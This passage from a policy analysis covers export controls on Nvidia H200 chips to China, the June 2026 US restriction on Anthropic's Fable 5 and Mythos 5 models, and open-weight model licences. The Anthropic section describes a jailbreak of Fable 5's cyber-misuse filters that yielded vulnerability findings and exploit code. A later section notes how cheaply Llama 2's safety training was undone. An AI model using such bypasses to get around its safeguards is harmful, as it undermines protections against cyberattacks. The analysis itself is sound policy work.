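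| US testing | A check by an independent American laboratory on a sample from each shipment | Delay, and a detour through the United States |
| Customer checks | Screening of remote users, and a list of those linked to China and seven other places | Staff time, and giving Washington the names of cloud customers |
| Military-use ban | No access for military, intelligence or weapons users | Very little |
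| Tariff | 25% on chips entering the United States on their way to China | Up to about $6,750 a chip |

The US government used the tariff to collect its share of the revenue. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* explains that US law does not allow a direct fee on exports, so the chips had to pass through American territory first. Nvidia would bring the H200s from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, to the United States, pay the tariff, have the chips tested and send them on to China. Chips that stayed in American data centres were exempt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). At the reported price of about $27,000 per chip, the tariff would have added $67.5 million to the price of a 10,000-chip order, less whatever Nvidia absorbed.

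Nvidia added its own requirement of full payment in advance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China, sources say*. A company that ordered 10,000 chips would have paid $270 million without knowing whether either government would let the chips through.

BIS counted American purchases of the H200 from the day it first went on sale. If US customers had bought a million, Nvidia could have sold 500,000 to China. That limit would have stopped rising once US customers switched to newer chips.

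The military-use ban placed little burden on commercial buyers because Beijing planned a wider ban of its own. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), Beijing planned to keep the H200 out of the armed forces, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises.

Customer checks would have been a heavier burden for companies that rent out computing power, such as Alibaba and Tencent. Most of their customers are presumably Chinese, so the list would have included almost everyone who used the chips. A company that used its H200s only to train its own models would have had few names to list.

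Another clause could have hurt these cloud companies more. It barred them and their customers from sharing the weights of any model trained on the chips with users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agreed. The clause has no exception for publishing weights, so, read literally, it would have prevented a laboratory that rented Alibaba's H200s from openly releasing a model trained on them, as most Chinese developers do with their models.

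None of the conditions concerned how a model behaves. BIS could easily check those that applied in the United States, such as the laboratory tests and sales figures, but it depended on the buyers' own records to learn who was logging in to a server in China. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a reason to distrust some of those records. It reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, using their academic status to justify the imports and obscuring ties to military and intelligence bodies.

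### From refusal to withdrawal

In the same week that BIS issued the rule, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 could not enter China. On 13 January officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. A Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard quoted one person briefed on the instructions, who called them "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s, about three times Nvidia's stock, and Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered those orders.

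Beijing soon relaxed the ban, at least formally. It approved the purchase of 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent while Huang was visiting China, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. The companies did not immediately place orders, and by then the American side was also causing delays. In February the US government was ready to license a sale to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the terms. Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 26 February that Washington had approved small amounts but the company had earned nothing from them.

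By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to The Standard. Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month to try to unblock the sales. In July, Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) described a plan to let the largest AI companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total and use them only to train models on public data. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) noted that Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments".

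ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the following weeks. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 August that China's economic planning agency had to approve every purchase (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

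About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter ending 25 October. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. That is probably more than the reported deliveries to the mainland, so some of them may still be in Hong Kong.

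### How close Huawei had come

In January 2026 Huawei's best widely used AI chip was still the Ascend 910C, and the Council on Foreign Relations judged the H200 far better for training than anything else available in China. Huawei then introduced the Ascend 950. Some industry analysts consider it roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the 950 has about half the performance of the H100, which has the same computing speed as the H200.

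These judgements may conflict because they are based on different measures. Huawei also links thousands of chips into one cluster, so a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. That takes more electricity, but China generates more than twice as much as the United States.

Memory is a harder problem for Huawei. An AI chip needs a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The H200 uses an advanced version that the United States bans from export to China when sold separately. Epoch AI calls HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production and expects that Huawei will not catch up with Nvidia by 2030 using Chinese-made HBM.

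Switching also means moving software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A skilled team can do this. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes that model as close to the frontier.

The largest gap between Huawei and Nvidia was still in quantity. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, in line with the Council on Foreign Relations' projection. Nvidia supplies the whole world, so this figure exaggerates the shortage in China, but Chinese demand still exceeded supply in mid-2026.

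Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025. For 2026 it predicted about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei. Huawei would gain only 10 of the 32 points Nvidia lost, and most of the rest would go to other suppliers. One of them is probably Alibaba, which launched a high-end AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, early in 2026. But these forecasts are poor evidence of chip quality, because Huawei was winning customers whom the government had forbidden to buy most of what Nvidia offered.

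Chinese chips had come close to the H200 for running finished models, which developers call inference, but not for training.

### What Chinese companies wanted

| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies by December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| Allowed by US licences | Up to 75,000 for each of about ten companies |
| Beijing's reported plan, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 in total |
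| Reported deliveries to the mainland, November 2026 | About 10,000 each for several companies |

The order figure probably overstates demand, since buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. The size of the American licences is also uncertain, as the 75,000 comes from The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, while the Financial Times gave up to 100,000. On either figure, Beijing planned to allow less than a third of what Washington would have licensed. TrendForce reported that Beijing's planned total was less than half of what the companies had requested from it earlier in the year.

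Some Chinese buyers sought the H200 before either government allowed it. In July 2025 a company owned by a county government in Jiangsu invited bids for 48 servers containing 384 H200s, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. A project in Xinjiang planned to use more than 8,000 H200s alongside 4,500 servers fitted with Huawei's 910C.

Unofficial prices show how much companies would pay. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Eight chips at the official price, with the full tariff added, would have cost $270,000, though the server contains other parts and a buyer may have paid less than the asking price. A university that bought two H200 cards that month paid 437,350 yuan for each, more than twice the official price, according to EconoTimes'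 *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Companies willing to pay such prices would not have refused the chip over a 25% tariff.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export controls, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. These companies also had a commercial reason to avoid Huawei, because it competes with them in cloud computing and AI models.

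### Three explanations

Nvidia gave some support to the idea that American conditions stopped the trade. In February it said that the terms had to be "commercially practical" or customers would move to foreign alternatives, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. Nvidia said customer checks were not the issue, but did not say which condition was. The negotiations delayed the first sales, but about ten companies had licences by May and Beijing still let almost nothing in. Beijing had asked companies to pause their orders the week before BIS issued the rule, and it had blocked the H20 five months earlier.

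Protection of Chinese chip makers fits the pattern of approvals much better. In January Chinese officials were considering requiring each H200 buyer to buy domestic chips too. By July they planned to allow H200s for training, where Huawei was weakest, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, also blamed protection, though he had reason to prefer that explanation to blaming his own department's rules.

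Brookings compares the policy with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. Regulators kept them out of domestic payments for years, accepting worse service while the local network, UnionPay, caught up. Brookings expects Chinese officials to tolerate slightly weaker AI models for the same reason.

The Chinese government also feared losing access to the chips again. DeepSeek and others had built systems around the H20, and Nvidia earned between $12 billion and $15 billion from it in 2024. Washington stopped the sales without warning in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in write-offs, then allowed them again in July and asked for 15% of the revenue in August. A Chinese company that bought H200s would therefore have written more software for chips that Washington could cut off at any time. American supporters of the sale hoped for this dependence, as Chinese commentators had noticed.

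The fear of hidden controls also comes mainly from the H20. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, and state media warned that foreign chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing, and no one has published evidence of a back door. But only two months earlier, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which included an option for location signals. Chinese officials then told companies in China not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it.

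The H200 rule deepened Chinese distrust of American chips by requiring every shipment to pass through the United States for testing. The testing was meant to reassure Washington, but Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with the chips there. Key recovery had caused similar distrust of American encryption in the 1990s.

Security fears explain why Beijing kept the H200 away from state bodies and let companies use it only with public data, two rules that do little to help Huawei. They do not explain why it limited the number of chips, since officials would hardly have let ByteDance and Tencent train models on the H200 if they had believed it contained a remote off switch. Beijing may also have been bargaining for better chips, though its response to the H200 counts against this. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,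 notes that some experts read Beijing's ban on the H20 as a bargaining tactic, and Washington did offer the much better H200 four months later. But Beijing then refused most of the H200s too, and a government holding out for better chips would have had little reason to do that.

Protection, together with the fear of another cut-off, is therefore the most likely main reason. The bargaining model needs one more quantity to include it. Let *d* be the harm that the buyer's government expects from the purchase, through lost sales for domestic chip makers and greater dependence on the United States. A company buys if *c* ≤ *g* + *s*, but its government approves only if

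*c* + *d* ≤ *g* + *s*

Suppose the American conditions cost a company 6, the switching cost is 8 and *d* is 20. Huawei's chips are much worse for training, so the capability gap there is 20, but it is only 4 for inference.

| Use | *g* + *s* | Company's cost (*c*) | Government's cost (*c* + *d*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 28 | 6 | 26 | Both accept |
| Inference | 12 | 6 | 26 | The company accepts and the government refuses |

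Even if Washington dropped all its conditions, the government's cost for inference would only fall to 20, and it would still refuse.

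## US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released its strongest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them without a licence. This time the seller's government restricted access, whereas Chinese companies went without most of their H200s because their own government objected to the purchase. No government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality, as the consultant Paul Triolo points out in Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened a misuse filter and made promises about future models.

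### From release to shutdown and back

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use its models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use, and its misuse filters are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that appear to seek or give help with a cyberattack.

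On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. After a series of tense calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, which it received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

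Americans could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hosting the models let the company shut them off worldwide within hours, but did not let it restrict access by nationality. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. He allowed Mythos 5 to go to listed organisations and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list named more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day but was still working with the government on when the foreign partners in Project Glasswing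 could have Mythos 5.

### Two accounts of the bypass

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

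Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Kimi is the most important example because its developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese, so a US order could not block a Chinese intelligence service from using it.

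Anthropic says it had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so an attacker who narrowly got past them would reach only routine work. The company classified Amazon's finding as routine work of this kind.

The Trump adviser David Sacks gave a different account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's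 release.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic tested what Amazon's method had extracted from Fable 5, while officials worried about what a better method might extract. With fewer filters, the same model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so a comparison on a few easy tasks cannot rule out a more dangerous bypass. Thousands of hours of testing before the release had not produced a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help, but Anthropic itself expected someone to find one eventually.

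Anthropic's evidence on the narrower question is strong. Its staff ran the tests and had a stake in the result because they wanted their product back, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company's position.

### Why officials acted anyway

In his letter, Lutnick cited the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials had a specific reason for concern. About two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls because the company had given Mythos to a foreign firm that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables,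 and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, identifies the firm as a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic had withdrawn the firm's access.

Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Such a group might copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on Mythos's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.

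Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Others spoke mainly about lost trust. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and a White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

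These reasons call for different remedies. A better filter would stop Amazon's method, but it would do little against a partner who leaked access to Mythos 5 or someone who collected ordinary answers to train a copy. From the first weekend, officials said that fixing the bypass could end the dispute, which suggests the bypass was their main concern, or at least the one they could most easily settle.

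Some observers suspected the controls were revenge, because the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic earlier that year. Sacks denied any link. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth undermined that denial by writing that every passing day proved his department had been right to remove the company.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lutnick's order relied on a new reading of the law, because neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor BIS's older policy on cloud computing had treated using a model over the internet as an export.

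Lutnick used a BIS "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. A rule would have applied to every developer, but the letter did not cover GPT-5.5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds other problems. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he applied it to nearly all foreigners. He also relied on a provision of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that the Commerce Department had never used, which allows interim controls on emerging technology.

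The essay identifies distillation as the government's best argument, since someone who can question a model enough may be able to reproduce part of it. But BIS does not treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner inside the United States as a release of technology, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for AI but not for other software.

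A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Members of the House had already asked, in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether the department had followed the required notice and interagency process. In July, after the controls had ended, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### What Anthropic agreed to

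Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. If the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The company admits that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

The company also made longer-term commitments to the government:

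- **Early access.** Officials can test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let officials test its fixes.
- **Joint research.** It will set up dedicated teams and give the government computing power for testing.

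Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Only some of this was new. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it says the commitments combine that work with new proposals. An executive order of 2 June had also invited developers to voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days. The filter and Lutnick's explicit threat are the clearest results of the controls.

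Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, including weaker AI models. Amazon's finding would have scored low on that criterion. The scale would therefore build a foreign availability test into safety decisions, except that the alternatives could be American as well as foreign.

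### A safety condition that no buyer signed

The settlement bound only Anthropic, but its main safety condition, a filter, took effect for every Fable 5 customer worldwide. No foreign government negotiated the filter and no customer signed anything. Because access to the model was hosted, Washington only had to persuade one company in San Francisco, whereas to keep certain customers out of a data centre in Malaysia it has to persuade or threaten the operator.

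Customers still decide whether to stay. Suppose that, after allowing for price, a task done by Fable 5 is worth 20 to a software company, the same task done by Opus 4.8 is worth 15, and the best rival model would be worth 16. The filter affects two customers very differently:

| Customer | Tasks the filter sends to Opus 4.8 | Average value per task | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software company | 10% | 19.5 | 16 |
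| Security testing firm | 90% | 15.5 | 16 |

The ordinary company does better to stay unless the filter redirects more than 80% of its tasks. The security firm would leave if switching cost it less than 0.5 per task. Opus 4.8 reduces the burden on both of them because a blocked request gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Other burdens fall on everyone. For example, Anthropic decided at launch to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

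Anthropic could not get a licence from another government, and refusing Washington's terms would have kept its best model off the market for as long as the controls lasted. Washington therefore had enormous leverage over Anthropic but only modest leverage over foreign users, who could use Kimi and other models instead.

### What foreign governments said

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, and pointed to £1.6 billion of spending on British AI companies and hardware (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

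The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. A Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode was another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call", and some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch".

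Newsday (2026) reported from the G7 summit in Évian that President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" and said France would increase funding for its own AI industry. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access despite the restrictions, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

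Reactions in Asia were mixed. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, urged the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, which would have replaced one American supplier with another.

European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts, data-centre investment and credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Röttger's plan would give buyers leverage, since Washington would lose something by cutting them off.

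Britain and France pressed Washington to restore access, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that using the best models served both Europe and the United States. These reactions came from buyers who still saw a wide capability gap. Their promises of domestic spending will take years to test, and some of the money predates the order.

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British safety testing institute, although similar American bodies had access. The American government had won earlier access in June, but it is unclear whether the June controls led to the British institute's exclusion.

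### What users did

The best public usage figures come from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers can reach many companies' models. It measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), tracks each developer's weekly share of tokens through June and concludes that the Chinese developer Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost. Z.ai had released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, four days after the order. Grouping the post's figures by country gives a different picture:

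| Week in June | All tokens | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Z.ai | Four other Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 13.9% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

The five Chinese developers together had 66.8% of tokens in the first week and 65.8% in the last, so Z.ai's new users seem to have come largely from other Chinese models. Z.ai's gain is also smaller than the table suggests, because an older GLM model already had nearly 2% of traffic before the order, according to the post's daily figures. Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 points over the month, but its traffic grew by more than a fifth because the platform was growing fast.

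One would expect a small effect. Fable 5 had been online for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it. Most could go back to Opus 4.8, so for many customers the best alternative was Anthropic's own older model.

Chinese models had also overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week ending 22 November was the 30th in a row in which they processed more tokens, so the run began at the end of April. Their share among business users had been at least 30% every week since early February, up from an average of 11% over the previous year, according to CNBC figures cited by Lena Park. In July they accounted for more than 60% of all traffic, about the same as in June, according to Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026).

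The lead then widened in the autumn. The weekly counts below appear to include only the most popular models:

| Week | All models | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 21.8 trillion |
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion | 19.2 trillion |

Automated agents explain this growth better than the June order does, since it came months after Anthropic had restored access. Agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens by November, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Cheap models are very attractive for an agent that rereads its own work dozens of times. In June, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. By November, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led the ranking.

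Token counts also exaggerate the commercial shift. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of OpenRouter spending on writing software, the platform's largest spending category, while the leading Chinese model accounted for 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*). OpenRouter's data also exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. None of these figures would include a bank that dropped a plan to build on American models.

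### Did the controls fail?

Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. In a British government test simulating a 32-step attack on a company's network, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and an earlier Mythos model did so more often. Cody thinks the order did little for security, gave OpenAI an advantage and deprived American defenders of a useful tool.

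He is probably right that the order kept little out of enemy hands. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted to do what Amazon's researchers had done could use Kimi. But it kept Fable 5 from anyone who might have found a deeper bypass during those 18 days, which would matter if officials used the time to strengthen their own systems. There is no public evidence of how much they did.

But the availability of alternatives does not explain why Lutnick lifted the controls. Sacks said the day after the order that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the bypass, and a US official told the Financial Times the same thing (The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026)). The administration lifted the order once the bypass was patched. If competition had forced the reversal, Lutnick would have had little reason to wait for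 the patch.

The order worked as a way of getting commitments from a seller. Anthropic fixed the bypass despite having called it too minor to justify a recall. The order may also have influenced OpenAI, which said on the day of the partial approval that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request (Reuters, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and cited Anthropic as proof that the government would act (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026).

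The value of those commitments is more doubtful. The government got a filter against one technique that, according to Anthropic's tests, gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers around the world. The promises of early testing and reporting are more useful, but part of that work was already under way. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also objects to the method, because the executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory approval for new models, but the letter imposed it ten days later with less process.

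The method may harm American companies later. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in 2013, compares the two episodes. The Obama administration responded with greater transparency, but European distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Such distrust narrows the capability gap. It is too early to see this in the usage figures, and the damage would probably be greatest among the governments and large companies that plan furthest ahead.

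### A domestic sale: the Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had tried to attach its own end-use conditions to a sale inside the United States. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to loosen the contract.

In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American firm, and Anthropic went to court. Froman concludes that the government, rather than the companies, will now decide whether a use is too dangerous.

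The Pentagon could buy capable models from OpenAI and other American developers, so the model predicts that it would reject a burdensome condition. But this condition may not have been burdensome, because the limits would have restricted little in practice if the Pentagon had no plans for either use. The Pentagon seems to have objected to a supplier having a say over military operations, much as the UAE objected to "sovereign operational restrictions" on the F-35.

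Unlike foreign buyers, the Pentagon could also punish the seller as well as leave. But Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's models was difficult to carry out. In mid-June, almost four months after the order, US officials and company executives said that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using the company's most advanced models. In October, Michael said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

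## Open-weight models and their licences

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and other developers publish the weights of their models, and a user who has the weights needs nothing more from the developer. A developer can still attach a licence to the download, and some of these licences contain end-use conditions. Unlike the export licences that BIS issues, they are private agreements between the developer and the user.

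### What the user gets

A user who downloads the weights can run the model on private computers, train it further on new data and give copies to others, without the developer seeing any of it. The developer also cannot withdraw a version that a customer's software depends on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts this as a benefit of open weights. Some kinds of safety research also need the weights.

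Publishing the weights also ends the control a developer has when it hosts the model, and AISI points out that the loss is permanent. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can reverse that training. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Meta had already learned that leaked weights are hard to recall. In February 2023 it offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent copyright notices, and GitHub removed a tool for downloading the files, but people who had saved copies kept sharing them.

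### Llama's conditions and the permissive licences

Meta lets almost anyone use Llama free of charge, including for business, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission. Users must display the words "Built with Llama" and follow a use policy that forbids military, espionage and nuclear applications, among others. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model.

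The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which are common among Chinese releases, contain no end-use conditions, so a weapons maker may use a model on the same terms as a hospital. The MIT licence requires users only to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights and requires users to mark the files they change.

Epoch AI labels the terms of each model in its database. Several Chinese developers began with restrictions and then dropped them:

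| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen-14B, September 2023: restricted use | Qwen3-235B, July 2025: unrestricted |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: restricted use | V4 Pro, April 2026: unrestricted |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, July 2025: restricted use | Kimi K2.6, April 2026: unrestricted |
| Meta | Llama 2, July 2023: restricted use | Muse Spark, April 2026: weights not published |

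OpenAI also put no restrictions on gpt-oss-120b, the open model it released in August 2025. The bargaining model predicts this when several suppliers give away similar products. A developer that wants its model to spread has little reason to keep a condition its rivals do not impose, even one that does not affect most users.

Moonshot may have reversed course with its next model, Kimi K3. According to the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal, the company lets developers run and adapt K3 for internal research or to build products for end users. Those uses don't include renting the model to others as a hosted service, which would compete with Moonshot's own service. If Moonshot is reserving that business for itself, the condition protects its income but does nothing to prevent misuse.

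### Chinese military researchers and Llama

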